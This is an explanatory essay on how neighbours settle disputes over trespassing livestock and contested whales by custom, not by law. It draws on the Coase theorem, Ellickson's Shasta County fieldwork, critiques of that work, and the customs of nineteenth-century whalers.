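# How neighbours settle boundary disputes by custom instead of law

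## What does it mean to settle a boundary dispute without law?

Neighbours can disagree about who may cross their shared boundary, who may use or take what lies beyond it, and who pays when something gets across and does damage. Suppose a rancher's cow pushes through a sagging fence and eats perhaps fifty dollars' worth of hay that the farmer next door was about to cut. The farmer could sue, and a judge would decide who bears the loss under local law. Or the two could settle out of court, using their sense of who would win to agree on a sum or on who rebuilds the fence. Or the farmer could phone the rancher, who would apologise, take the cow home and mend the fence, without either of them considering what a judge would decide.

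The telephone call and the mended wire follow a norm, a rule of conduct that people follow and enforce among themselves without the state. A boundary norm governs who may enter, use or take what lies across a line, and what a person owes after a crossing. An entitlement is what a person may claim against others, under either a norm or the law. A farmer who expects an apology and a repaired fence has an entitlement in this sense even where a court would award nothing. If the rancher never turns up, the farmer can still resort to self-help, which is enforcement by the injured party without officials. It ranges from gossip at the general store to damaging the rancher's property.

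When only fifty dollars is at stake, custom is attractive because it can keep transaction costs low. These are the costs of learning the rules, bargaining, settling and enforcing, and a single hour with a lawyer could cost more than the hay. But a norm binds the rancher only if someone can enforce it. Robert Ellickson, the American law professor whose fieldwork started much of the modern research on the subject, argues in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (1989) that members of a close-knit group can do this, because their continuing relations give each of them the power and the information to sanction the others. It helps if the relationship is multiplex, meaning that two people deal with each other on many matters. In the ranching country that Ellickson describes in *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), the same two families might share a water supply, help with each other's controlled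 burns and serve in the same volunteer fire department. A motorist who hits a stray cow on the highway and drives on to the next state has no such ties to its owner.

### Where property rights come from

The example of the cow and the hay raises an old disagreement about where property rights come from. Legal centralism is the view that the state alone creates them. On this view, the farmer has a right to the hay because a government stands ready to back the claim. Without a government, the farmer would merely possess the hay and could keep it only by force. Ellickson takes the term "legal centralism" from the economist Oliver Williamson and says that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, the ecologist Garrett Hardin and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, among others, have at times slipped into the view. Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, instead traces the term to Marc Galanter, a scholar of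 law and society, who borrowed it from John Griffiths to criticise colleagues who studied public courts and overlooked everything else that settles disputes.

The opposing view is that rights can grow out of custom with nobody in charge. Ellickson defends it with the rules whalers used to divide their catch and with John Umbeck's 1977 study of the California gold rush, where early miners worked out property rights in their claims with very little government around them. A custom that matches the statute is weak evidence for this view, because a legal centralist can reply that people follow it with the courts in mind. Stronger evidence comes from places with little or no state rule, and from places where custom and statute conflict and people follow the custom.

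On the blog Cafe Hayek, DBx (2022) praises Ellickson's 1991 book *Order Without Law* and objects only to its title, arguing that evolved custom is itself a kind of law. This is largely a matter of vocabulary. Ellickson keeps the word "law" for rules that governments enforce, and a reader who prefers the wider usage can still ask whose rule the neighbours follow and who enforces it. The anthropologist Yngvesson makes a more serious objection in *Beastly Neighbors*, a 1993 review of the book. Yngvesson argues that law and neighbourliness cannot be separated, since the ranchers and smallholders who make friendly telephone calls also petition, lobby and sue one another as part of one continuing struggle. Ellickson's theory partly supports this. As Yngvesson reports it, a close-knit group always has some foundational rules, "legal or otherwise", that secure its members' basic rights. A custom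 about stray cows depends on somebody owning the field, and in rural America a public official usually keeps the record of who that is. Settling a dispute without law must therefore mean only that the neighbours decide what one of them owes the other, and see that it happens, without consulting the legal rule on that point.

### Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) sets out a famous theory of bargaining over legal rights, using the example of cattle that damage a farmer's crops. It disputes the view of economists who thought it generally desirable to make whoever does harm pay for it, through damages or a tax. Coase argued that harm runs in both directions, because the damage requires both cattle and crops, and protecting the farmer imposes a cost on the cattle-raiser. The economic question is which arrangement yields the greater total value.

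The Coase theorem, which came out of the paper, is the claim that if transaction costs are zero, the rule of liability does not change how resources are used. Coase reaches it through an arithmetic example in which a farmer and a cattle-raiser work adjoining land. The crop sells for $1 a ton, and fencing the farmer's land costs $9 a year. The first three columns below give Coase's figures for the damage. The last gives the most the farmer would pay, if the cattle-raiser were not liable, to have a herd of four cut to the size shown.

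| Steers in the herd | Crop loss a year | Loss added by the last steer | Farmer's top offer to cut the herd from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | – | $9 |
| 1 | $1 | $1 | $8 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $6 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 | – |

In Coase's example, a cattle-raiser is liable for the crops the steers damage. With up to three steers, paying for the lost crop ($6 at most) is cheaper than building a $9 fence. With four, the damage reaches $10 and the fence is cheaper. Whether the cattle-raiser wants four steers depends on what a steer earns, which Coase leaves open. Suppose each earns $4 a year after all other costs, and the pasture can feed no more than four. Three unfenced steers bring in $12 and cost $6 in damages, which leaves $6. Four unfenced steers also leave $6, but four fenced steers leave $7, so the cattle-raiser keeps four and builds the fence.

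If the cattle-raiser is not liable for crop damage, the cattle-raiser has no reason to fence in the four steers. The farmer would lose $10 of crop but can prevent this with a $9 fence, so no reduction of the herd is worth more than $9 to the farmer. Removing only the fourth steer is worth $3, because the farmer would save the $9 fence but lose $6 of crop to the other three. That steer earns the cattle-raiser $4, so the cattle-raiser would refuse $3 and the farmer builds the fence. The herd and the fence are the same as under liability, but the farmer now pays the $9 a year for the fence instead of the cattle-raiser.

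This works in general because turning down money costs as much as paying it out. If the farmer would pay $3 to have the third steer removed, keeping it costs the cattle-raiser $3, whether in damages paid or in a payment forgone. The reasoning doesn't depend on fences. Coase imagines a tract whose crop sells for $12 and costs $10 to grow, next to a herd that destroys $3 of it. A liable cattle-raiser would rather pay the farmer something under $3 to leave the tract unplanted, and the farmer, who nets only $2 from planting, will accept anything above $2. If the cattle-raiser isn't liable, the farmer would spend $10 to get $9 of crop and so gives up planting without being paid, which leaves the land idle under either rule.

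All of this assumes that making a deal costs nothing and that the parties know who holds the right to begin with, since otherwise they have nothing to trade. Coase called costless dealing "very unrealistic" in the same paper, because a real transaction involves finding the other party, making terms known, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that people keep to it. When those costs exceed the gain from a deal, no deal happens, and the legal rule affects what gets built.

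If a steer in the example earns $2.50 instead of $4, a liable cattle-raiser does best with two steers, no fence and $3 in damages. A cattle-raiser who is not liable keeps four unless the farmer pays to have two removed, which would take at least $5 and is worth at most $6 to the farmer. If arranging that bargain costs more than the $1 difference, the farmer fences instead, so there is a fence under one rule and none under the other. The bargain might fail even if arranging it costs less, because each side would like the whole dollar. Ellickson notes that several Chicago scholars of the 1960s assumed that two parties could bargain at almost no cost, but that by the 1980s even Chicago scholars had largely given this up, because two parties who can deal only with each other both have reason to hold out.

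George Stigler named the Coase theorem, and according to Econlib he had been among the sceptics. He recalled a dinner at the home of the economist Aaron Director where the Chicago economists began twenty to one against Coase and, after two hours of argument, all agreed with him. Coase accepted the theorem's logic but not how people used it. In 1981 he likened the detailed study of a world without transaction costs to divination by goose entrails, and in his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), he treated the theorem as a stepping stone towards studying economies where transactions do have costs. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) reviews six decades of ambiguity and controversy over the theorem and constructs a version that is valid as economic logic, but this does not show whether an actual farmer and rancher come close to meeting its conditions.

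### Open range and closed range

Coase's two liability rules have real counterparts in American ranching country, which makes his theorem easier to test than most. Districts called closed range correspond to his case with liability. They follow the old English common law, under which an owner is strictly liable when his livestock stray and damage a neighbour's property, meaning he pays even if he wasn't careless. Open range roughly corresponds to the case without liability. There, a cattle owner is generally not liable for accidental trespass on unfenced land, however carelessly he managed the herd, and a farmer who wants protection has to fence the cattle out.

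The open-range rule was once more common in the United States than the English rule. Ellickson cites an 1892 legal treatise that listed twenty-one states with open range and thirteen with the English rule. California adopted open range statewide in 1850, when it had few farms and many cattle, so fencing the occasional field was presumably cheaper than fencing the whole countryside. As farms spread, the legislature closed the range county by county, and in 1915 it made strict liability the rule everywhere except in six thinly settled northern counties.

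Farmers in open range still have some legal claims. A landowner whose property is wholly enclosed by a "lawful fence" can recover damages if cattle get through it. The Californian definition, essentially unchanged since 1919, requires three tight strands of barbed wire on firm posts no more than sixteen and a half feet apart, with one strand at least four feet off the ground. A rancher who deliberately drives cattle onto someone else's land is also liable. The labels describe the law and are a poor guide to the landscape, since many ranchers in open range keep their animals behind fences.

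### Bargaining from the law, or ignoring it

If the Coase theorem described real neighbours, a switch from open to closed range would change who pays whom but leave herds and fences as they were. Unchanged fences would not be enough to confirm the theorem, though, because neighbours who had never heard of the switch and kept settling matters by custom would leave them unchanged too.

Settling a dispute without law can differ from settling it by law in how people go about it. Ellickson spells out what Coase's neighbours would have to do. They would look up the law to learn who holds which entitlement and treat that as fixed. They would let no violation pass, since enforcing a right costs them nothing, and they would settle each quarrel separately instead of setting stray cattle off against a favour with the water supply. Richman makes a related distinction between two kinds of private settlement.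 Business people who avoid court but know what a court would order are acting in the "shadow of the law", a phrase that Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser made popular with a study of divorce settlements, and the state's power still backs their deal. In order without law, by contrast, people use gossip, shunning or violence instead of the courts, and the rules they enforce may contradict the statute.

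Fences don't show whether a rancher knows which rule covers the land, whether anyone pays after a trespass and who pays whom, or whether any of this changes when the rule does, so field researchers had to ask. Ellickson looked for a place where the rule had changed often enough to make the answers informative. He chose Shasta County in northern California, where the county board had closed the range in one district after another since 1945, and asked landowners whether they bargained on the basis of the law or ignored it.

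## What did the Shasta County study find about trespassing cattle?

Shasta County lies at the northern end of California's Central Valley, where the grassy plains around Redding rise into brushy foothills and then mountain forest. Beef cattle are its main farm product. A 1945 state statute gave the county's elected board of supervisors the power to close the range, and no other California county had that power for the next twenty-nine years. A 1981 county map showed twenty-eight closed areas, in each of which the board had changed the rule that Coase varied in theory.

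Ellickson considered about half a dozen places in California before choosing Shasta, where he studied the foothills northeast of Redding. In 1973 the board had closed fifty-six square miles there, around the hamlet of Round Mountain. In 1982 it refused to close another ninety-six square miles next door, around Oak Run. Ellickson could therefore compare how people behaved before and after the rule changed, and how neighbours behaved under different rules at the same time.

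He concentrated on the southern edge of the Round Mountain closure, which is close to a random line for comparing the two sides. It runs straight for eight miles, from foothills at 2,100 feet to forest at 4,400, and nobody who drafted the petition lived near it. If the petitioners had drawn it around the worst trouble spots, any difference between the sides might have come from the existing trouble and not from the law.

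### The interviews and their weaknesses

Ellickson conducted seventy-three interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners: eleven cattle ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of "ranchettes", rural lots of roughly five to forty acres whose owners rarely earn much from farming. He also spoke to fifty specialists who deal with stray cattle, such as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters, fence contractors and county officials. A few people counted as both. He gave the private individuals invented names.

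Ellickson acknowledges that twenty-eight landowners is a small sample and that he did not choose them at random. He sought out people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or campaigned over the range, and he thinks they were older, better off and more active in local affairs than their neighbours. Cooperative people were probably more willing to talk to him. He used no standard questionnaire, because it might have made people uneasy. He also suspected that a few landowners had distorted past events in their own favour.

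Ellickson used the specialists partly to check the landowners' accounts, along with two kinds of government record. He searched the files of the local courts, which do not index cases by subject, so he also asked the clerks what they remembered. He hired an expert to compare aerial photographs from October 1973, two months before the closure, with others from August 1980. The expert saw no change in land use that cast doubt on the interviews. The photographs are limited evidence, because the planes flew too high for them to show fences or single animals, and landowners may already have expected the closure by October 1973.

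### What people knew about the law

Ellickson asked twenty-five landowners whether they lived in open or closed range, and twenty-one answered correctly. He warns that this high score is probably untypical, because the fight over the Oak Run petition had ended only months earlier. Of eleven landowners he asked, only three had known when they bought their land which kind of range it was in.

Knowing the type of range did not mean knowing the law. Most landowners thought the cattle owner "has the rights" in open range and the victim has them in closed range, with no exceptions. Two of the most sophisticated open-range ranchers did not know that a farmer behind a lawful fence can recover damages. Nobody Ellickson met, lay or professional, had a complete working knowledge of the rules. The best informed were the county's animal control officer and the state brand inspector, neither a lawyer,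 and even they did not know that deliberately driving cattle onto a neighbour's land is unlawful everywhere.

Lawyers, judges and insurance adjusters understood the law less well than the landowners in some respects. They tended to assume, wrongly, that a cattle owner in closed range is liable only if he has been careless. They also knew almost nothing about where the closed areas were. One adjuster believed that the whole county was closed range. Two others could have found the map but implied that they wouldn't bother before settling a claim.

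### The customs

Nearly everyone accepted that owners are responsible for what their animals do, in both open and closed range. One cattleman compared grazing cattle on a neighbour's land for free to sitting down uninvited at a dinner that another man's wife had cooked. When Kevin O'Hara's cattle got through a broken fence and destroyed a neighbour's corn, worth less than $100, he insisted on paying. This happened in closed range, where the law favoured the neighbour, but O'Hara said he would have felt just as responsible in open range.

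Agreement with the norm was weakest among the ranchers for whom it was most expensive. Ellickson calls them traditionalists. They lease mountain forest for the summer and let their cattle wander there unfenced. Two of the traditionalists around Round Mountain held that anyone who objected to stray cattle should fence them out, which is the open-range rule. The "modernists", who keep their herds behind fences all year and irrigate some pasture for the summer, had much less reason to think so.

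A second custom, which softens the first, is that victims should "lump" small losses, or bear them without making a claim. When a landowner phones the owner of a stray, the call isn't meant as a complaint, and the owner is glad to learn where a valuable animal is. The two often agree to leave the cow there until the next roundup, which may be months away. The landowner then provides feed worth perhaps $10 to $100 and doesn't ask for payment. Ranchers who cannot identify a stray drop it off free of charge at the cattle auction yard so that the brand inspector can find its owner. The inspector estimates that they drop off about 300 head a year.

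Country life makes small losses easy to bear. Thousands of deer cross these foothills each winter, and one rancher expected to find thirty or forty in his hayfield on any given night, so a neighbour's stray cow seems minor. Absorbing losses without claiming for them also saves money when the losses run both ways. Suppose two ranchers each lose $40 of grass a year to the other's strays, and pressing a claim costs $30 in time and trouble. They break even if both let it go, but if both press their claims, the $40 payments cancel out and each rancher is $30 poorer.

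When cattle stray in only one direction, the damage doesn't even out. By a third custom, neighbours keep a rough mental account of who owes whom. The account covers the whole relationship, so a farmer who keeps losing grass to a rancher's cattle may be content if the rancher has been generous about water. Neighbours are expected to put up with modest imbalances, especially when they foresee plenty of chances to even things out. The norms entitle the neighbour who is owed to do something about it only when the account is well out of balance.

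The fourth custom is to make up for damage in kind, not with money. Ellickson explains that if your goat eats your neighbour's tomatoes, the custom is to help replant them, because handing over cash would be cold. The president of the Shasta County Cattlemen's Association recalled that other cattlemen once told his father off for setting a bad precedent by paying damages for a trespass in a closed area just south of the county. O'Hara had to work hard to get his neighbour to take the money for the corn.

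Larry Brennan's dispute with Frank Ellis illustrates these customs. Brennan raised a few horses on a large ranchette in open range, where he had stacked six or seven tons of baled hay without a fence. Cattle belonging to Ellis, a big rancher with little regard for his neighbours, ate it. Ellis believed that open-range law was on his side, but he still offered Brennan hay from his own barn as compensation. Brennan had lost $300 to $500, but he declined. He thought he shouldn't have left the hay unfenced, and he preferred to have Ellis in his debt because that gave him some influence over Ellis's later behaviour. Ellis was deliberately running his herds on other people's land, which also gave Brennan a strong legal claim, though Brennan didn't know it.

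Brennan's reasoning shows how the mental account works and how it can fail. A favour owed is worth something only if the debtor stays and cares about the debt. Ellis's creditors pursued him soon afterwards, and he left the county in May 1982.

### How rarely anyone claimed

In most years nobody in Shasta County filed a lawsuit over damage by trespassing livestock or the cost of feeding strays. A clerk who had worked in one of the local courts for eleven years could not remember any small claims of that kind. Ellickson found only two disputes in the area where a victim had gone to a lawyer, and only one of those reached a court. Other residents described the people involved as "odd ducks" and "bad apples".

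People rarely claimed on insurance either. Ellickson interviewed adjusters at the two companies most likely to cover such losses, and their answers suggest the companies together received fewer than ten trespass claims from the county in a typical year. Usually, a ranchette family's horse had escaped and trampled a homeowner's shrubs. An adjuster at the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall any rancher claiming for trespass damage in twenty years.

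Court files are better evidence here than interviews because nobody can embellish them. But they don't show why people didn't sue, and a victim in open range might not have sued simply because he had no good case. Ellickson's best answer is that about half of the landowners who explained their restraint to him owned land in closed range, where the law would have backed them.

### Who pays for the fence

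A boundary fence is a large shared expense, unlike the occasional nuisance of a stray cow. In 1982 the wire and posts for a mile of four-strand barbed wire cost about $2,000, and a contractor would charge at least that much again to put it up. Most people did the work themselves.

Ellickson's 1991 book, *Order Without Law*, covers how neighbours divide the cost of fencing in more detail than his 1986 article. *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, a history of animal trespass in the lands that British emigrants settled, summarises his findings. In open range, ranch and ranchette owners split the cost of new fencing. In closed range, a rancher who fenced his cattle away from a ranchette owner's shrubs and garden paid the whole cost. In both places, neighbours never billed each other for repairs, though they rarely did the work together.

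The first two of these findings seem to suggest that the law had some influence, because in closed range the rancher is also the one the law would hold liable. But the kind of neighbour may matter more than the kind of range. Two ranchers who share a boundary both gain from a fence, and one persuaded his neighbour to help add a fourth strand to theirs. A ranchette owner with a garden and no cattle gains much less than the rancher next door, who is also protecting his own animals from rustlers, poisonous plants and bulls of poor pedigree. If custom makes whoever keeps the animals pay, ranchers would pay for most fences beside ranchettes whatever the law was. Separating the two explanations would require comparing ranchers who border gardens in open range with those who border gardens in closed range.

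Ellickson generally looks for the costs that a custom saves. Ranchers might not bill each other for repairs, for example, because this saves them working out what an afternoon of fence-mending is worth. *Among the Tribes of Shasta County* (1993), a review essay on his book, questions this explanation. Most ranchers hire day labourers at some point, so they know the going rate or can easily find it out. Their reluctance to charge may come from shared ideas about what a neighbour is, and the difficulty of naming a price may be a result of the custom, not its cause. The rebuke to the cattleman who paid cash fits this reading well, because his fellow ranchers objected even though the sum was already settled.

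### Why the rule made no difference

The finding that liability rules left fences and payments alone can be set against what different theories predict when the board closes the range.

| If neighbours ... | Fences and herds | Who pays after a trespass |
|---|---|---|
| follow the law and bargain at no cost (Coase's example) | stay the same | changes with the rule |
| follow the law but find bargaining costly | may change | changes with the rule |
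| follow custom and ignore the law | stay the same | stays the same |

Ellickson found that the legal rule on trespassing cattle affected neither how people used the land nor who paid whom. Coase had correctly predicted the first result but wrongly expected the rule to affect who paid, as David Friedman points out in *The Irrelevance of Law*, his review of Ellickson's book in *Reason*.

The Coase theorem was right about fences, but for a reason that Ellickson calls "exactly backward". The theorem assumes that bargaining is costless, whereas in Shasta the law had no effect because using it was costly. Before a hay farmer could bargain from a legal right, he would have to find out which range he was in and what the rule was, and then be ready to prove the loss and press the claim. Caplan (1992) quotes a passage from Ellickson's book saying that Coase wrongly assumed people learn and enforce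 their starting rights without effort, and that costs arise only when they begin to trade.

Transaction costs were high only for neighbours who used the law. Settling a dispute directly cost little, because a telephone call cost almost nothing and the two already knew each other and expected to go on dealing. Neighbours followed the custom because it was the cheaper way to settle a small dispute, which suggests that they should rely on it less as the sum at stake grows. In Ellickson's interviews, victims of unusually large losses were more likely to ask for money, which fits this prediction.

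The lack of change in fencing is weaker evidence than the lack of change in payments, because many ranchers had their own reasons to want fences. Ranchers paid about $10 a month to graze a cow and calf on fenced land and about $3 on unfenced land with the same amount of feed, so fencing was worth roughly $7 a month for each cow and calf. A herd of 200 needs at least 2,000 acres of unirrigated pasture. A square of that size would have a boundary of about seven miles, and the fencing materials would cost $14,000. The fence would be worth about $8,400 to the rancher over a six-month season, enough to cover the materials in less than two years.

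Fencing makes much less financial sense in the mountains. A hundred cattle there may need 30,000 acres of forest, with a boundary of about twenty-seven miles. Fencing materials alone would cost around $55,000, for a gain of perhaps $2,800 a summer, and winter snow wrecks the fences. Lowland ranchers would therefore fence their land and forest lessees would not, whichever rule applied. A lawyer who kept livestock told Ellickson that he didn't know which areas were open range and wasn't concerned, because he would fence his own land either way.

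The real test is therefore who pays, and the evidence on that is consistent but limited. Ellickson states that the type of range never affected how residents settled a trespass dispute. But only eleven of the landowners held land solely inside the Round Mountain closure. If closing the range had led one victim in ten to start demanding money, a random group of eleven would include no such person nearly a third of the time. The interviews can rule out a large effect of the law on these disputes, but not a modest one.

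### Why people fought over a rule they ignored

Cattlemen and their critics gathered signatures, packed hearings and held grudges for a decade over which trespass rule applied. This is hard to understand if the law made so little difference.

The Round Mountain closure began after mountain cattle got into John Woodbury's unfenced alfalfa more than a dozen times in the summer of 1973. Woodbury says he telephoned John Caton, the local supervisor, each time. He and others had already collected 72 signatures for closing the range. Few people came to the hearing in December, and the board voted four to one for closure. The cattlemen soon regretted their absence and named the area "Caton's Folly". When opponents of Ellis's loose herds petitioned to close the range around Oak Run in late 1981, the cattlemen were ready. The petition drew 42 signatures, and two counterpetitions drew 146 and 24. Thirteen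 people spoke against closure and six for it, and the board unanimously rejected the petition, with Caton now on the cattlemen's side.

Part of the explanation is that residents believed closing the range would also make cattle owners pay for collisions on the roads. Ellickson thinks they exaggerated this, but the fear made traditionalists reluctant to let cattle roam in closed range. The law therefore affected behaviour in a way that matters for how far his main finding applies. A closure did not change how neighbours settled a trespass, but it could reduce trespasses by reducing the number of loose cattle. Woodbury suffered almost weekly incursions in 1973 and only a couple a year by the early 1980s, after many of the mountain lessees had given up their leases. Ellickson doesn't say why they gave them up. If the closure contributed, the law did more to protect Woodbury's alfalfa than neighbourly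 custom had.

People also used the threat of a closure as leverage. Caton told Ellis that he would support the Oak Run petition unless Ellis fenced a dangerous three-mile stretch of road. Ellis put up the fence just before the hearing, at a cost of perhaps $10,000, and Caton then opposed the closure. Animal control officers used the threat more gently, mentioning to careless owners in open range that the board might come under pressure to close the range.

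Liability and leverage don't explain why modernists, who kept their cattle behind fences, usually joined the traditionalists against closure, or why Brennan, who had lost his hay to loose cattle, helped draft the larger counterpetition. The 1991 book explains these alliances by status. According to Yngvesson, it treats the closure fights as a contest between an old agrarian order and an urban rival over who has "what place in the sun". This fits the people involved better than a calculation of damages does. Many ranchette owners admired the cattlemen and their ways, and voting to keep the range open was a way to support the kind of place they had moved to.

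### Was the group equal, and was the law really absent?

Yngvesson argues that this rivalry counts against the theory. If the residents were fighting over whose way of life would prevail, she says, they were hardly a close-knit group, because some of them had far more power than others. The ranchers had deep roots, an association and long dealings with county officials. The ranchette owners were mostly newcomers, with few allies even among themselves. Lumping a loss might then be a sign of weakness. Courts tend to treat quarrels between neighbours as a nuisance and dismiss them or send them to mediation, and a filing fee can exceed the claim, so a ranchette owner might bear the loss for lack of any other option. Officials added to this, she says, by answering complaints with an explanation of the cattlemen's rights in open range.

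Yngvesson also distrusts the label "odd ducks", which Ellickson took from the residents he interviewed. He treated quarrels involving such people as departures from the normal order, while she thinks these quarrels were part of how residents settled what the normal order would be.

Ellickson's own evidence supports much of this. He concedes that people with few animals may see no mutual advantage in letting things go, and the damage between a gardener and a neighbour with several hundred cattle will never even out. At least eight ranchette owners near Oak Run paid for fences to keep Ellis's cattle out, and at least two of them thought he was acting within his rights. Brennan partly blamed himself for leaving his hay unfenced. All of these people acted as the open-range rule would have them act, at least some of them because they believed a version of it was the law.

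But weakness can't explain why ranchers claimed least of all, since they had the money, contacts and knowledge to press claims. The largest ranchers whom Ellickson interviewed had never charged anyone for boarding strays or been charged themselves, though some knew that the law allowed it. Homeowners and ranchette owners, who supposedly had no choice but to put up with the damage, made the two or three insurance claims against ranchers each year. Victims in closed range, where the law favoured them, spoke of letting things go in the same terms as victims in open range.

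The two accounts therefore fit different pairs of neighbours. Ellickson's account of reciprocal restraint works well for ranchers, whose cattle stray onto each other's land and who expect this to continue for decades. Yngvesson's is at least as good for disputes between a rancher and a ranchette owner, because the losses ran mostly one way and the victims turned to officials much more often. A firmer division is not possible from Ellickson's figures, since he reports how many landowners of each kind he met but not how many trespasses each kind suffered or what followed.

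Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, makes a broader version of the complaint. He thinks Ellickson treats law as the technical rules that lawyers know, and so overlooks ownership and even the county itself, which is a legal creation. He would rather call the result order without lawyers. His objection doesn't affect the narrower finding, because O'Hara and his neighbour both took for granted whose corn it was, and custom settled only what O'Hara should do about it.

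### The same rule in the nineteenth century

Interviews are a good way to learn how people settle a quarrel, but a poor way to learn whether a law changed how much wheat a county grew. In *The Coase Theorem and California Animal Trespass Law*, Vogel (1987) studied Coase's question using regressions, which estimate how one quantity moves with another while holding other measured differences fixed. He examined how closed-range laws affected farm output in California counties between 1850 and 1877. Ellickson called it the study closest to his own in subject, though not in method.

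The stakes were far higher in 1850s California than in the Shasta County Ellickson studied. J. F. Glidden did not take out the first patent on barbed wire until 1874, and a mile of fence in the 1850s cost an estimated $300 to $600. Ellickson puts that at roughly a family's yearly income, whereas an average family income in 1981 would have bought at least five miles of fence, installed. Fence costs this high could decide whether a farmer planted at all, so it was worth knowing which party the law required to pay them. By Ellickson's own reasoning, people should give more attention to the law when that much money is at stake than when they are disputing a few bales of hay.

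Evidence from the Great Plains supports this. Huang, in *Fence Laws*, collected every change in county fence law in eight states, from the earliest legislative sessions to 1930, and compared neighbouring counties that had different rules. Who bore the liability had lasting effects on land use, the value of farm output and where people settled. This contradicts the strong form of the Coase theorem, in which resources end up in the same use under any rule. Medema and Zerbe (1998), in *The Coase Theorem*, distinguish the strong form from a weaker one, in which resources end up in an efficient use, but not necessarily the same one.

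Huang's result need not contradict Ellickson's. A family deciding where to farm on the Plains had no neighbours yet, and so no history of favours to rely on, but they could learn from the fence law before planting whether they would have to enclose their crops. How settlers got their land may also matter. Medema and Zerbe argue that a liability rule leaves long-run land use unchanged only if newcomers must buy the favoured right from someone who already holds it, so that its value is built into the price of land. Where settlers could still claim public land cheaply, a rule that favoured farmers would draw more of them in. Shasta's landowners in 1982 had already bought their land and chosen how to use it, and still had to decide how to treat their neighbours.

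## How did whalers decide who owned a struck or drifting whale?

A stray cow in Shasta County usually did less than a hundred dollars' worth of damage, and the neighbours knew who owned the cow and the field. Whalers quarrelled over much larger sums, and nobody owned a whale until somebody caught it. In the mid-nineteenth century, a single whale from the seas north of Japan could be worth $2,350 or even $3,000. An average American family earned about $600 to $800 a year later in the century. The historian Robert Deal points out in *Laws of Honour* (2010) that a ship might go weeks or months without a catch, so one more whale could decide whether a voyage made money.

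Two crews could easily have a claim to the same whale. Whalers rowed up to a whale in a small boat, harpooned it with a line attached, and let it drag them until it tired and they could kill it with a lance. Before then, the harpoon might pull out, the line might snap, or the crew might cut the line to avoid being pulled under. Storms also tore dead whales away from the ships towing them. If a second crew then killed the whale or found it floating, somebody had to decide who owned it, usually very far from any court.

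Ellickson argues that whalers were a close-knit group even though they hunted in every ocean. Most American captains came from a few small ports in southern New England. Nantucket, an island where most families were related by marriage, had over half of the region's whaling ships in 1774, and New Bedford had half of the country's in 1857. Nantucket captains also worked abroad, and 149 of them had commanded British whalers by 1812. Whaling ships that met at sea often stopped for a "gam", a visit of several hours in which the officers exchanged letters, supplies and news of whales. A captain who cheated another could therefore expect to meet him or his friends again. Ellickson found no sign that a trade association or a government had drawn up the rules that English-speaking whalers used. He identifies three main customs and explains each by what whalers hunted and how they hunted it.

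### A whale on a line

British whalers off Greenland followed a custom called fast-fish, loose-fish. A whale was "fast", and belonged to a crew, as long as a line or anything else connected it to their boat or ship. If the connection broke, the whale was "loose" and anyone could take it, whether alive, dying or dead.

Ellickson ties the custom to the right whale, the main prey in those waters, which swims slowly and puts up little fight. A line usually held, so the crew that did the hardest part of the hunt, getting the first harpoon in, usually kept the whale. Rivals gained little by waiting nearby for others to do the work. But right whales often sank soon after dying, and the crew then had to cut the line. The carcass floated up a few days later, when its killers might be far away, and whoever found it could keep it.

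The custom was fairly easy to apply because it depended only on whether the whale was fast, meaning attached by a line to the first crew's boat. When the line had disappeared underwater, whalers relied on a flag that the first crew raised after harpooning the whale. Other crews then presumed the whale was fast unless they had convincing evidence that it wasn't.

This rule was clear, but it could be harsh. William Scoresby, an English captain who described the trade in an 1820 book, wrote that a crew towing a dead whale through a storm would lose it to the next ship if the line broke. He still defended the custom. He reasoned that if a crew could keep its claim to a loose whale by staying close enough, captains would argue about how close was enough, and others would let loose whales escape for fear of a lawsuit.

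Deal's *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* describes an 1805 case in which an English judge applied the custom strictly. A whale had dragged a boat under the ice after the crew climbed out, and men from another ship captured the whale when it surfaced with the boat still in tow. The judge gave the whale to the second crew because nobody from the first had still been in contact with it. The second crew had to return the boat but kept the harpoon and line, which the judge reasoned had become the whale's property and so passed to its captors.

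### A whale with a harpoon in it

Many American whalers used a different custom, "iron holds the whale". The first crew to get a harpoon into a whale, with or without a line, had the sole right to capture it as long as they kept up what Ellickson calls "fresh pursuit", meaning that they still intended to take the whale and had a good chance of doing so. In some places they also had to claim the whale before another crew began "cutting in", or stripping off the blubber.

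This suited crews who used drogues, a technique they had learned from Native American whalers. A drogue was a float, perhaps two feet square, tied to the far end of the harpoon line. The crew threw it overboard to tire the whale and mark its position. Since no line ran to the boat, these crews would have had no claim under the fast-fish, loose-fish rule.

Drogues worked well against sperm whales, which swim faster, dive deeper and fight harder than right whales, and so more often broke a line or forced the crew to cut it. Sperm whales also travel in schools, and a ship that met a school did best to wound as many whales as possible before going back to kill them.

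A crew that had killed a whale could plant a waif in it, a pole with a small flag on top, to show that the crew was nearby and would soon return. A waif protected a claim for longer than a harpoon did, because it proved that the crew had once had the whale firmly under control. In 1868, a court upheld such a claim even though another ship had cut into the whale the day after the first crew killed, anchored and flagged it.

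The rule "iron holds the whale" gave captains more to argue about, because they had to judge whether a pursuit was still fresh or how long a flag should protect an absent owner. Ellickson argues that Greenland whalers would have gained very little from a rule that caused these extra arguments. In sperm whaling, by contrast, a custom that required the whale to be held by a line would have given crews much less reason to strike first.

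### Sharing a whale between two claimants

Around the Galápagos Islands, a crew that put a drogue on a sperm whale split it equally with the crew that killed it. Ellickson thinks this encouraged a useful division of labour, in which the first ship to reach a school could wound many whales and leave later arrivals to kill them. The equal split also left little to argue about. An English court recognised the custom in Fennings v. Lord Grenville (1808), but the owners of the ship that had placed the drogue lost because they had brought the wrong kind of claim.

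On Cape Cod, a dead finback whale belonged by custom to the whaler who killed it, and he paid a small reward to whoever found it on the beach. Finbacks swim exceptionally fast, and whalers killed them from a distance with explosive bomb-lances. The dead whales sank immediately and usually washed ashore some days later. In Ghen v. Rich (1881), a finder had instead sold the whale to a business that boiled blubber into oil. The judge made the business pay the whaler damages, reasoning that nobody would hunt finbacks if any finder could keep them.

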